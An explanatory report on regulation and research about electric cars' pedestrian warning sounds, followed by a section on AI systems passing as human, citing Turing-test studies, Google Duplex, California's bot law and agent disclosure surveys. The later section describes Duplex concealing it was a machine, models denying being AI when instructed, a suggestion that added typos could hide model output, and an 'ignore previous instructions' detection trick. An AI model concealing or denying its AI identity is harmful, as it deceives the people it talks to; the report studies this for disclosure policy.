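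Japan's *Partial amendments of Safety Regulations of Road Transport Vehicles Act* had already adopted the UN requirements but prohibited the switch that pauses the sound, with effect from 8 March 2018 for new models and 8 October 2020 for models already in production.

The EU took longer to introduce the ban. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/839* (2019) did so, citing only the need to match the UN rule. The ban applied to newly approved vehicle types from 1 September 2021 and to all new vehicles registered from 1 September 2023, more than nine years after the EU had first required a switch. Manufacturers may still provide a quieter setting, but under EU law it too must meet the minimum sound levels.

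### How the UN and US standards differ

NHTSA published the American standard in 2016. It based the minimum sound levels on models of what pedestrians can hear over background noise, and the standard differs from the UN's in ways that people on the street would notice.

| | UN Regulation 138 | US standard |
|---|---|---|
| Upper speed | 20 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Sound when stationary | Optional | Required, except in park |
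| Cue to changing speed | Pitch | Loudness |
| Ceiling on loudness | 75 dB(A) at 2 metres | None |
| Checking | Authority approves the type before sale | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and must recall those that fail |

**Upper speed.** A car doing 25 km/h must emit an alert sound in the United States but not under the UN rule. NHTSA's modelling showed that most cars coasting at 20 km/h are still hard to hear, so the extra range probably helps pedestrians on slow streets, though residents hear the added sound for longer. The UN rule permits sound above 20 km/h, so manufacturers can use the same system in both markets if it meets the American requirement.

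Someone walking past a driveway in Europe may get no warning that a car is about to pull out until it moves. In the United States, a car in gear has to make a sound even while stationary. This gives blind pedestrians more information but adds the noise at junctions that Sauerburger had warned about.

The UN rule requires a car's sound to rise in pitch by 12 per cent as the car speeds up from 5 to 20 km/h, while the US standard requires the sound to become at least 3 dB louder at each step from standstill to 10, 20 and 30 km/h. A listener could mistake the increase in loudness for a car approaching at a steady speed, which also sounds louder as it gets closer. Pitch is less ambiguous, because the approach of a car at 20 km/h raises its pitch by only about 1.6 per cent. A change of pitch also adds no noise for residents, whereas each 3 dB step doubles the sound power. However, the UN cue works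 only if the pedestrian can hear the tone that changes, and the regulation requires only one such tone.

The UN standard sets a maximum sound level, which protects residents from manufacturers that would make their cars much louder than necessary. The American rule sets no maximum and leaves the decision to manufacturers, whose customers may not want a loud car either.

Under the UN system, a national authority has a representative vehicle tested before it approves the type, which should catch an inadequate design before the car goes on sale. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The authority normally reviews the factory's own checks every two years and can withdraw approval if production vehicles fall short. Under the American system, a car with an inadequate design can go on sale and remain in use until its manufacturer or NHTSA finds the fault. The manufacturer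 must then repair the cars already sold.

### Noise returns to the agenda

In the 2020 amendments, UNECE clarified that alerting systems could operate outside the required speed range and while a hybrid's engine was running. This raised the question of how much sound a car should be allowed to add when safety did not require it.

The working party returned to the subject in February 2024. UNECE's *UN R138* (2024) records that some countries thought the proposed amendments balanced safety against noise, while others wanted to wait. The World Blind Union welcomed mandatory sound in reverse and optional sound when stationary or above 20 km/h. OICA objected to a proposed limit on sound at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, and to a definition of "natural sound" that it thought favoured particular technologies. After the working party agreed a compromise, the European Commission's expert complained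 that the new version moved further towards separating alerting systems from safety.

EU governments supported the amendments anyway. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/1775* (2024) explained that the changes would make measurements in the frequency bands more reliable and make the alerting rules consistent with the limits on vehicle noise. The amendments came into force on 10 January 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations.

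The disagreement continued in 2024, when carmakers argued in OICA's *Proposal for a new supplement to the 02 series of amendments* (2024) that Regulation 138 should deal only with safety and leave noise to a separate UN regulation. The working party could not reach a decision that September. The World Forum later adopted a supplement, described in UNECE's *UN R138* (2025), that set a maximum of 75 dB(A) for stationary or reversing cars. The original ceiling had applied only to cars driving forwards.

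### Adoption outside Europe

By the time of that vote, 59 parties applied Regulation 138, which means they accepted approvals issued under it but did not necessarily require every new electric car to make a sound. Japan made the sound compulsory before the EU did. The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

China's national standard took effect in 2019. Its drafters probably worked from the UN text, because the minimums of 46 and 51 dB(A) that Hsieh and colleagues tested match the UN minimums for single bands between 630 and 1250 Hz. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) circulated a draft standard for quiet vehicles in November 2024.

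Australia is among the latest countries to require quiet vehicles to make a warning sound. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 113/00* (2024) applied to new models from 1 November 2025 and to all newly made vehicles from 1 November 2026. It covers passenger cars through to heavy lorries, but not motorcycles. Manufacturers may comply with either the UN or the US standard, so they don't need to develop a separate system for the Australian market. But one electric car waiting at a junction may therefore hum while the next is silent, and pedestrians can't rely on the same cue to tell whether each is accelerating.

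### The cars already on the road

None of these laws required owners to add a sound to an older car. The EU placed the duty on manufacturers of new vehicles, and Australia's rule depends on the date of manufacture. Japan's deadline for "existing models" applied to newly built cars of those models, not to cars people already owned.

Retrofitting was technically possible, as Toyota's optional humming device for the Prius had shown. But a compulsory programme would have required contacting each owner and paying for the work. Without such a programme, silent cars disappear only as owners scrap them. A hybrid sold without a warning sound in June 2021 and driven for 15 years would still be silent in 2036. The ban on pause switches also did not apply to cars already in use, so drivers of some European cars registered before September 2023 can still turn the sound off.

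## 2019 to 2026: what happened once cars had to make a sound

By the early 2020s, some electric and hybrid cars on British roads made a warning sound and others, mostly older, did not. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (Wadud, 2025) combined police records with estimates of distance driven to compare casualty rates. For every billion miles driven between 2019 and 2023, electric cars injured or killed 57.8 pedestrians, combustion cars 58.9 and hybrids 120.1.

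These are rates per mile, which the early American studies could not calculate. The rate for electric cars was 0.99 times the rate for combustion cars (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.08), so the two rates probably differed by less than 10 per cent. Electric cars are heavier, but the pedestrians they hit were no more likely to be killed or seriously injured than those hit by combustion cars.

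### Whether the sound reduced collisions

From July 2019, the United Kingdom required new models to make a sound, so Wadud compared the five years starting in 2019 with the previous five.

| Pedestrian casualties per billion miles | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 137.2 | 57.8 | 0.42 |
| Hybrids | 201.6 | 120.1 | 0.60 |
| Combustion cars | 73.6 | 58.9 | 0.80 |

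The rule did not change combustion cars, so their 20 per cent fall roughly shows how much safer pedestrians became for other reasons. If electric cars had followed the same trend, their rate would have fallen to about 110, but it was 47 per cent below that. The rate for hybrids would have fallen to about 161, but it was 26 per cent below that. Wadud concluded that the sound requirement had probably contributed, but warned that the data could not show this for certain.

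The yearly figures give less support to that conclusion. The rate for electric cars dropped from 329 in 2014 to 132 in 2018, although the early rates are unreliable because so few were on the road. The rate then fell to 84 in 2019 and 57 in 2020, when the rule still applied only to newly approved models. It dipped to 51 in 2021 but returned to 57 in 2022 and 58 in 2023, even though cars with a sound made up a rapidly growing share of the electric fleet. Britain had 292,000 electric cars at the end of 2021 and 806,000 two years later, and by then every new one had to have a sound. Yet the electric rate rose from 0.91 times the combustion rate in 2021 to 1.02 times in 2023.

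Some older electric cars, such as the Nissan Leaf, already made a sound, which might explain why the later arrivals made so little difference. If so, the rule changed less when it took effect in 2019 than it might seem, which makes it harder to credit the rule with the fall.

Hybrids fit the expected pattern better. Their rate fell every year, from 2.9 times the combustion rate in 2019 to 1.7 times in 2023, as it might if cars with a sound were gradually replacing silent ones. A change in who drove hybrids could have had the same effect. Many of Britain's hybrids are taxis, and if private buyers made up a growing share of owners, the average hybrid would have spent less time among pedestrians.

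Electric cars were also changing in other ways. Early models had a short range, and the average electric car did not cover as many miles a year as a combustion car until 2019. Newer cars are more likely to brake automatically for a pedestrian. Wadud suggested checking whether low-speed collisions had fallen more than others, since the added sound matters most at low speed, but the police data included only the road's speed limit, not the car's speed.

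Automatic braking also makes the equal rates harder to interpret. Electric cars are newer on average than combustion cars and probably more likely to have it, so quietness could still be causing collisions while automatic braking prevents others. The rates are also averages over all pedestrians, so a substantial extra risk to blind people would barely change them.

### Why a London study found twice the risk

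A year earlier, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. *Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero* (Edwards, Moore and Higgins, 2024) examined British collisions from 2013 to 2017. It found 5.16 pedestrian casualties per 100 million miles for electric and hybrid cars together, compared with 2.40 for combustion cars, a ratio of 2.15. The ratio was 2.69 in towns, and there was no significant difference in rural areas.

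The study is better known for the claim that these cars are three times as dangerous in towns, which Neff and Fitzpatrick repeat in *Why electric cars need to be heard as well as seen*. That number, 2.97, comes from a term in the statistical model that divides the urban ratio (2.69) by the rural one (0.91). The direct comparison in towns is the urban ratio alone, 2.69.

Police records did not show the engine type for 24 per cent of the casualties. When Edwards and colleagues assumed that combustion cars had caused all of these casualties, the overall ratio fell to 1.63 and the urban ratio to 2.05. So the missing data cannot explain the whole excess.

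Most of the conflict with Wadud disappears once hybrids are considered separately. In 2017 Britain had about ten hybrids for every electric car, so the London result is mainly about hybrids, and Wadud also found that hybrids had about twice the casualty rate of combustion cars. Only these ratios can sensibly be compared, because the absolute rates differ. The London rate for combustion cars is equivalent to 24 casualties per billion miles, a third of Wadud's figure for nearly the same years, largely because the London study used a much higher estimate of how far people drove.

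Taxis may explain much of the hybrids' poor record. Wadud assumed that the average hybrid covered the same distance as other cars, but taxis and private hire cars drive three or four times as far as a typical private car, mostly in towns. If a quarter of hybrids were taxis that drove four times as far, the fleet would have covered 1.75 times the assumed distance, and the rate would fall from 120 to 69. The real share of taxis is unknown, so this example shows only how sensitive the rate is to the assumed distance.

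On average, electric cars did better than hybrids both before and after 2019, even though hybrids use their engines some of the time. This is further evidence that silence was not the main cause.

In August 2026, figures from the Belgian road safety institute Vias revived the concern. Pedestrians or cyclists were involved in 42 per cent of injury accidents with an electric car, against 27 per cent for all vehicles. *Les accidents impliquant des usagers faibles sont plus fréquents* (Dufrane, 2026) reported this as evidence that quietness was to blame. But these percentages, like those Hanna used in 2009, do not measure the risk per mile. Wadud cites a study of Virginia from 2017 to 2023 that found no such difference.

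### Hearing a car and locating it

Vias also tested hearing directly by playing 70 people, half of them blind or visually impaired, recordings of combustion, electric and hybrid cars with several levels of background noise. At 10 km/h, the listeners missed the hybrid and electric cars more often than the combustion cars. At 20 km/h, they missed 18 per cent of the hybrids, 11 per cent of the combustion cars and 7 per cent of the electric cars, according to newmobility.news' *Silent threat?*.

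The electric cars did slightly better than the combustion cars at 20 km/h. Their advantage over the hybrids may come from the particular cars recorded, because both types must meet the same limits. On a closed track, Vias found that three combustion cars all produced about 55 dB at 10 km/h, while two electric cars with their warning sounds on differed from each other. It recommended a higher minimum level, frequencies that people hear more easily and a standard sound for all brands.

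Pedestrians need to locate a car as well as detect it. Chalmers University of Technology's *Electric cars and their warning signals difficult to locate at low speed* describes a 2025 experiment on whether people could tell where the warning sounds were coming from. Each of the 52 participants stood or sat in the middle of a ring of 24 loudspeakers, with recorded noise from a quiet city car park in the background. The loudspeakers simulated one or more cars 7.5 metres away, and participants pointed to the cars with a toy gun converted into a laser pointer.

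Participants easily located a combustion engine. All three types of warning sound were harder to locate, and the hardest was one with only two tones. When three cars emitted the two-tone sound at once, no participant located all of them within the ten seconds allowed, and most could not tell whether they were hearing one car or several.

Leon Müller, one of the researchers, explained that an engine produces short pulses containing all frequencies, which the ear can locate more easily than a steady tone. Single-tone reversing alarms are hard to locate for the same reason. The experiment simulated stationary cars, and a moving car would have given listeners more clues as its sound shifted from one side to the other. But a blind person crossing a car park may well encounter several cars waiting to move. European rules don't require a stationary car to make any sound, and if several do, the pedestrian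 may not be able to tell from the sounds which way is clear.

Choosing a sound that people can hear easily may not ensure that they can locate the car. *Human Response to Electric Vehicle Noise* (Müller, 2026) notes that strongly tonal sounds may do well in tests with a single car and still be difficult to locate when several similar cars are present. The legal test measures one car with a microphone 2 metres away, so it cannot reveal this problem.

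### Judging acceleration and recognising a car

A pedestrian crossing in front of a car also has to judge when it will arrive. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, commissioned three virtual-reality experiments on this and describes them in *Perception of electric vehicles with AVAS*. Participants estimated when a car would reach them, decided whether to cross in front of it and said whether it was accelerating.

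When cars moved at constant speed, participants did about equally well with combustion cars and electric cars, whether or not the electric cars made a warning sound. When an electric car accelerated, participants overestimated how much time they had, and their decisions to cross would more often have led to a collision. The warning sound helped them notice the acceleration and slightly improved their decisions, but they still did better with the combustion car.

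Hearing a car but not its acceleration can be dangerous, because the pedestrian may have less than half the time they expect. A car 20 metres away takes 7.2 seconds to arrive at a steady 10 km/h, but only 3.3 seconds if it accelerates from that speed at 2 metres per second squared. The accelerating car would also pass 20 km/h after about 1.4 seconds, with 14 metres still to go, and the UN rule would then no longer require it to make a warning sound.

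UDV concluded that the rise in pitch required by the UN rule does not tell pedestrians enough about acceleration. The required rise is only about two semitones, and people may not notice it or know what it means. UDV recommended adding a cue for acceleration itself, testing for that cue, and requiring the sound above 20 km/h. It thought manufacturers could do this without exceeding current loudness limits.

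Irish researchers studied whether people realise that the sound is a car at all. Wilson (2026), in *Silent EVs*, reported in January that many people still struggled to connect the artificial sounds with an approaching vehicle. Flaithrí Neff of the Technological University of the Shannon, who worked on the study, said people could not tell how far away the cars were or which direction they were coming from.

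Neff and Fitzpatrick explain that the study's first phase was an international survey of the experiences of pedestrians with and without impaired vision. The study had not tested their hearing, despite the article's headline that people still couldn't hear electric cars. A survey can show what people find difficult, but not how often they fail to notice a car or whether the cars they remember had a working alert sound. The researchers planned to develop measures of how well people detect, locate and recognise a car in time to stay safe.

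The Irish survey and the Swedish experiment both suggest a gap in the rules, since a car can meet the required sound level while listeners misjudge its position or fail to recognise it as a car. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, notes in *Electric vehicle study underscores value of academia to standards* that some sounds meet the standard but are not always audible over background noise. NSAI could help bring such findings into the European rules.

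The US and European laws aim for more than detection, but regulators turned those aims into limits on loudness and pitch because testers can measure these reliably on a track. The rules don't require evidence that a listener can tell where the car is.

### What residents hear

People who don't need the warning hear it too. Berge and Haukland mention complaints in *The concept of adaptive AVAS* from residents whose neighbours parked electric cars near an open bedroom window. The reversing sound was especially annoying because it could be 10 to 20 dB above the background noise on a quiet street.

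NHTSA had predicted that the added sounds would raise overall noise in towns by less than 3 dB, which it considered imperceptible. But two sounds with the same measured level can differ greatly in how much they bother people. In *Effects of low-level electric vehicle noise on attention*, Müller, Forssén and Kropp (2026) tested this with 60 people in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Loudspeakers outside a closed window simulated 350 electric cars an hour passing slowly, 7.5 metres from the building. The participants did an attention test with only faint background noise and with each of three kinds of warning sound.

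The simulated traffic measured 60 dB(A) outside the window. Indoors, the total was only about 21.5 dB(A), including 19 dB(A) of artificial ventilation noise, well below the 30 dB(A) that the World Health Organization recommended in 1999 as a limit for undisturbed sleep. Participants still noticed the cars. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their annoyance 11 to 12 points higher than in silence when the cars emitted filtered noise or a mixture of many tones, and 19 points higher with a two-tone sound. They also found the attention test more mentally demanding with the two-tone sound than in silence, although they did no worse on it.

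Every simulated car made the same tyre noise, so the effect of the warning sound can be isolated by comparing the three sounds with each other, but not by comparing them with silence. The two-tone sound caused about 7 points more annoyance than either of the others. The experiment did not include combustion cars or electric cars without a warning sound, so it cannot show whether residents would be better off with either. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people generally found electric cars less annoying than combustion cars, though adding a warning sound tended to reduce that advantage.

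The researchers also measured participants' skin conductance, which rises with physical arousal. The two-tone sound produced the strongest responses, but they differed significantly only from responses to the many-toned sound, not from those in silence. This is weak evidence that the warnings put residents under stress.

The two-tone sound came from a Tesla Model Y in reverse, so the experiment in effect simulated a street where 350 cars an hour make a reversing sound. Residents are more likely to hear one car reversing into a driveway, perhaps late at night with the window open, which might annoy them more or less than steady traffic. The participants also heard each sound for only about six minutes. Still, the sound that annoyed them most was also the hardest to locate in the earlier experiment. Manufacturers could therefore replace it with one that is better for both residents and pedestrians,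 unless the existing sound turns out to be much easier to detect.

### Sound that adapts to its surroundings

A fixed sound level can be too loud on a quiet street and too soft on a busy one. Berge and Haukland, at the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, considered a system that measures background noise and adjusts the warning's volume to match, as some reversing alarms do.

In a 2019 study, eight people stood or sat beside a road and pressed a button when they heard a Nissan electric van approaching at 20 km/h. Three were blind or had severely impaired vision, and the others wore eye masks. The researchers varied the van's warning sound and played city noise through a loudspeaker. They treated 11 metres, about two seconds away at that speed, as the minimum safe distance for hearing the van.

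With natural background noise of about 40 dB(A), participants heard the van well before that point even when its warning was off. Its tyres were so loud at 20 km/h that switching on the manufacturer's sound made no measurable difference to the total noise. One of Berge and Haukland's main aims was to find out whether a quieter warning would be safe at night, but they could not do so from this test. They would have needed to repeat it at 10 km/h, when tyre noise is lower.

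Raising the background noise to 50 dB(A) cut the distance at which people heard the van by about 55 per cent. At 65 dB(A), close to the average in central Copenhagen, several participants failed to hear it in time even with the warning set to 60 dB. A blind person deciding whether to start crossing needs still more notice. Walking across a road 7.3 metres wide takes about 6.9 seconds, during which a car at 20 km/h travels 38 metres. Participants did not hear the van from that far away in any test with background noise of 50 dB(A) or more, so a pedestrian would have depended on the driver to slow down.

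The test involved one electric vehicle and only eight listeners, but it shows how hard it would be to solve the problem with louder warnings. If every car became louder as traffic noise rose, each would add to the noise that the others had to overcome. The paper suggested using satellite positioning to limit louder warnings to places such as crossings and schools. This would help less on other streets, which blind people also have to cross.

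Turning the sound down at night is easier to justify, but manufacturers can't go below the legal minimum. The UN minimum for a reversing car is 47 dB(A) at 2 metres, which is still clearly audible on a street with 40 dB(A) of background noise. A manufacturer could lower a louder reversing sound to that level without a change in the law. Going further would require regulators to accept a lower minimum on quiet streets, and the Norwegian study did not establish that this would be safe.

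### Owners who want a different sound

NHTSA postponed the American rule's deadline by a year in 2018 and by another six months during the pandemic. As a result, manufacturers did not have to fit compliant sounds to all new electric and hybrid cars until 1 March 2021, ten years after President Obama signed the Act.

Within a year, Tesla had to recall more than half a million cars over a feature called Boombox, which let drivers play music or other sounds through an external loudspeaker. If drivers used it while moving, it could mask the alert sound. The alert had worked when the cars were delivered, and Boombox was added later. Tesla fixed the problem with a software update that turned Boombox off in drive, neutral and reverse, so owners didn't have to bring their cars in.

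Carmakers also wanted to let drivers choose among approved alert sounds. In 2017 two industry associations asked NHTSA to allow this, arguing that no single sound would satisfy every buyer of a model. They later suggested a maximum of five sounds. In 2019 NHTSA proposed allowing any number, since each sound would still have to meet the standard. The UN rule already let manufacturers offer a choice without a fixed limit.

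The proposal divided organisations of blind people. The National Federation of the Blind supported a "reasonable number" of sounds because it thought choice would make the cars more acceptable to buyers. The American Council of the Blind had once agreed but now wanted uniformity, with no choice for owners. The Seeing Eye, which trains guide dogs, wanted the same sound on every car regardless of manufacturer. The Perkins School for the Blind submitted 554 comments from students, staff and others. Of these, 282 used nearly identical wording to oppose a menu of sounds, so they are better evidence of an organised campaign than of separate judgements.

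In March 2022 the federation and the carmakers also pointed out that online guides were showing owners how to disable the alert sound. They thought owners who disliked the sound would be less likely to disable it if the car offered alternatives. NHTSA called this speculative. Many of the people who had complained to the agency over the years wanted no sound at all, so a choice of five sounds would not have satisfied them.

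NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Minimum Sound Requirements* (2022) rejected the proposal that July. Neither side had supplied research on whether a choice of sounds would affect safety or sales, so the agency took the more cautious option. It also thought that a manufacturer limited to one sound per model had reason to choose a widely acceptable one, while a long menu could include obscure sounds that appealed to only a few owners. The Irish survey four years later gave some support to the concern about recognition, but it did not compare uniform sounds with varied ones.

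The decision still let manufacturers give each model its own sound, so American pedestrians did not get the uniformity that The Seeing Eye had asked for. It also did not stop owners from disabling the equipment. The federal standard applies to manufacturers and repair shops, but NHTSA generally has no authority over what people do to their own cars. The agency pointed out that states could require owners to keep the sound working and that insurers could penalise those who switched it off.

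## 2018 to 2026: software that passes for a person

A pedestrian who doesn't hear an electric car may still see it, but someone who gets a phone call or a written message can judge only by the voice or the words. For decades that was enough to recognize a machine, because chatbots lost track of conversations and synthetic voices sounded flat. Like engine noise, these flaws alerted people only by accident, and engineers were trying to remove them.

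### A red flag for machines

In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a law to keep machines identifiable, at a time when most software was still easy to spot. It would require designers to build autonomous systems that people were unlikely to mistake for anything else, and require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Walsh compared the design requirement to a 2004 Californian law that banned toy guns from public display unless they were clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers would not mistake them for real ones.

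The proposal takes its name from Britain's Locomotives Act 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards (55 metres) ahead of a steam-powered road vehicle. Walsh thought the Act was sound in principle because people had a right to a warning until they had adjusted to a new technology. He accepted, though, that it restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it.

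Besides warning people, the flag-bearer required by the 1865 Act had to help horses past the engine and signal to the driver when to stop. The Act also limited vehicles to 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns, and banned drivers from sounding the whistle, presumably because the noise frightened horses. An AI system that announces itself warns people but doesn't help them or give them a way to stop it.

Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead of the vehicle until 1896, when lighter vehicles became exempt. Walsh thought society might likewise repeal a red flag law for AI once such systems were normal.

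Walsh thought the worry was already justified in 2015, because machines and people were becoming hard to tell apart. Walsh admitted once explaining to a friend how a supermarket checkout recognised fruit, when a person was actually identifying it through a camera. Apple's voice assistant, Siri, gave joking answers when Walsh asked whether it was a computer. Walsh doubted that this fooled many people, since a couple more questions would expose it, but considered it a bad precedent.

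### Duplex and California's bot law

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two phone calls for software developers. A program called Duplex booked a haircut in one call and asked a restaurant about a table in the other. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm" and never said it was a machine, and the people who answered seemed not to notice. It could handle only a few narrow tasks, but a receptionist taking a booking rarely asks about anything else.

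Google's engineers had added the hesitations partly to cover pauses while the program was still processing. The hesitations also helped disguise the program as a person, at a time when regulators were requiring carmakers to add a sound that identified their vehicles.

Critics objected that Google had deceived the people Duplex called. Within days the company promised that the program would identify itself, and in a demonstration for reporters that June, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service. No law required this, so Google had to judge for itself what the public would accept.

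California passed the first US state law on the subject that September, and it took effect in July 2019. It applies to automated online accounts that communicate with people in California, but several conditions must hold before anyone breaks it:

- The person using the bot must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity.
- The purpose must be to deceive that person knowingly about the content of the communication.
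- The aim must be to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable. A company whose bots pose as satisfied customers would probably break the law. The original Duplex calls probably would not have, because the law covers websites and apps rather than phone calls, and because the request for a haircut appointment was real.

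The California law is much narrower than the rules for cars because it requires proof of intent. A regulator testing a quiet car measures the sound and doesn't have to ask why it is missing. Misleading the receptionist breaks the California law only if someone meant to do it, for one of two purposes. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that the law gives little guidance on how to disclose reliably in a live conversation.

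### Whether people can tell in writing

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. Judges who were only guessing would choose the program half the time.

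Some programs received minimal instructions to pass as human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges chose each program over the real person, across 1,023 games.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online recruits | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
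| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges did worse than guessing against GPT-4.5 with the persona, because they picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they identified the same model correctly almost two-thirds of the time. Whether a model passes for human therefore depends heavily on what its deployer tells it to do. Judges also picked ELIZA, a crude program, over a person in 23 per cent of games, which suggests that some of them weren't trying very hard.

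Most judges made small talk, which was not a very effective way to identify the program. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or used a known trick, such as telling the program to ignore its previous instructions. A receptionist is unlikely to try either on a caller who might be a patient.

Asking outright whether one is talking to an AI is more natural, and judges did so in 19 per cent of games. Gausen and colleagues tested how far people can rely on the answer, using about 7,000 written exchanges and 42,000 spoken ones. Models often disclosed that they were AI under ordinary instructions, but did so much less when playing a human character. They hardly ever did so when instructed to deny it, so the answer is least reliable when a deployer wants to conceal the AI.

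People in a Turing test know that one of their partners is a machine. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday conditions. The researchers put 786 people into teams of three to work on a task by text chat, and in some teams one or two members were AI agents. They told participants about the agents only afterwards, once each participant had been asked whether each teammate was human or AI.

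Participants labelled 32 per cent of the AI teammates and 28 per cent of the human ones as AI. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Participants who knew more about AI were no better at telling the two apart.

Yet in teams with one AI member, a statistical model that analysed features of the chat identified the AI in 95 per cent of cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The AI teammates used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and were more conversational in tone. Participants paid more attention to speed and tended to suspect fast repliers. But speed did not reliably identify the AI in the mixed teams, and across the whole experiment AIs tended to reply more slowly.

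Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured how this gap changed from one generation of models to the next. Their 3,824 judges read short stories about situations such as a lie or a misunderstanding. Each story was followed by a question about it and two answers, one from a person and one from an AI model. Some judges had to pick the AI answer and others the human one.

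The study scored judges' sensitivity on a scale where 0 means guessing. Judges looking for the AI answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against the newer GPT-5. Scores for judges looking for the human answer fell further, from 1.10 to 0.27, even though the two tasks are logically the same when there are only two answers.

A simple statistical model could still identify the source of GPT-5's answers 92.5 per cent of the time, down from 98.3 per cent for GPT-4. The most obvious clue with GPT-4 had been that it wrote noticeably longer answers than people did, and judges had relied on that. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, which left subtler signs such as denser punctuation and a lack of typing errors. A deployer could probably hide these by telling the model to make a few mistakes.

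Machines have not passed for people in every experiment. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats with humans and AI agents identified them correctly 72 per cent of the time. The agents wrote much longer messages than the people, which may have given them away. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), by contrast, people judging dialogues performed near chance at most lengths, so longer dialogues did not generally help them.

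Software has a mixed record at detecting AI too. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 was better than people at recognising answers from AI models of its own generation, but the AI judges in the Turing Hotel experiment were right only 47 per cent of the time. The statistical models that did so well had been trained on examples of the same task and the same AI systems. A person who gets an unexpected email has no such examples, and would need to suspect something before looking for a detector.

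### Voices and faces

Speech gives listeners more clues. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems, including ones from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies. In early trials the systems often said, unprompted, that they were AI assistants, so the researchers told some of them not to and discarded recordings in which they still did. Then 397 people listened to recorded dialogues and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine.

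None of the systems passed. Listeners took them for human in 7 to 31 per cent of judgements, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for those speaking Chinese. The systems' answers made sense, but their rhythm was too regular, and they rarely hesitated or used fillers such as "um". Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, and those least familiar 64 per cent.

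The researchers had evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed one clue that a real caller might have given. But the listeners knew that some of the speakers were machines, and they had nothing else to do. They made their last judgements in September 2025, and the systems were even older, so current voices may do considerably better.

A machine that only has to read a script can already be much more convincing. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the first 10 to 15 seconds of four scam calls, complete with "uh" and "um", and had two people and two voices from a commercial speech program read them. Listeners correctly judged whether the voice was human or synthetic in only 37.5 per cent of the clips, which is worse than chance. A scammer may need only those first few seconds to keep someone on the line. The exact figure means little, though,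 because the study had just 22 listeners and four voices.

Video still seems to be harder to fake in conversation. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) reports that 80.5 per cent of people who talked to an AI agent on video said they recognised it as an AI within ten seconds, most often because of how it moved or sounded. The researchers gave away the answer by asking participants how long they had taken to notice they were talking to an AI, and some may have overestimated how quickly they noticed.

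The experiments support disclosure most strongly for written text, where people often do little better than chance at telling software from a person and have only the words to judge by. For speech, the case depends on how much the machine has to improvise, and it is likely to grow stronger as synthetic voices improve.

### Agents that contact strangers

People who open a chatbot's website generally know they will be talking to a machine. Gausen and colleagues note that companies now also build AI into phone lines and messaging services, where people are used to reaching a human. An AI agent can also start the conversation itself, in which case the other person hasn't chosen to deal with a machine.

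*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Only three of the 30 could watermark the images or other media they generated.

The researchers' summary, that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, goes further than their evidence. They read public documents and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose it without documenting it, and some that promise to disclose it may not. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments. The index does establish that an outsider usually can't find out what an agent will tell the people it contacts.

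Thirteen of the agents were enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents. A firm might set up an agent to act whenever an email arrives, without an employee's involvement. The platforms' developers generally left it to their customers to tell people that they were dealing with an AI. A carmaker has to fit the alert sound before selling the car, whereas a platform developer can sell an agent without a disclosure and rely on thousands of businesses to add one.

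A practical reason for the arrangement is that the business knows whom its agent will contact and in what setting, while the platform may not. But the business often can't inspect the underlying model, and neither party sees everything the finished agent does. If an agent writes to a stranger without disclosing that it is an AI, the platform can blame the business's settings, and the business can blame the platform's defaults.

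### Incidents, and how little anyone has measured

Evidence that undisclosed agents have harmed people is much weaker than evidence that people fail to recognise them, and consists mostly of individual incidents. Researchers studying cars could eventually calculate casualties per mile driven, but there is no comparable count of how many people agents contact or how many are harmed as a result.

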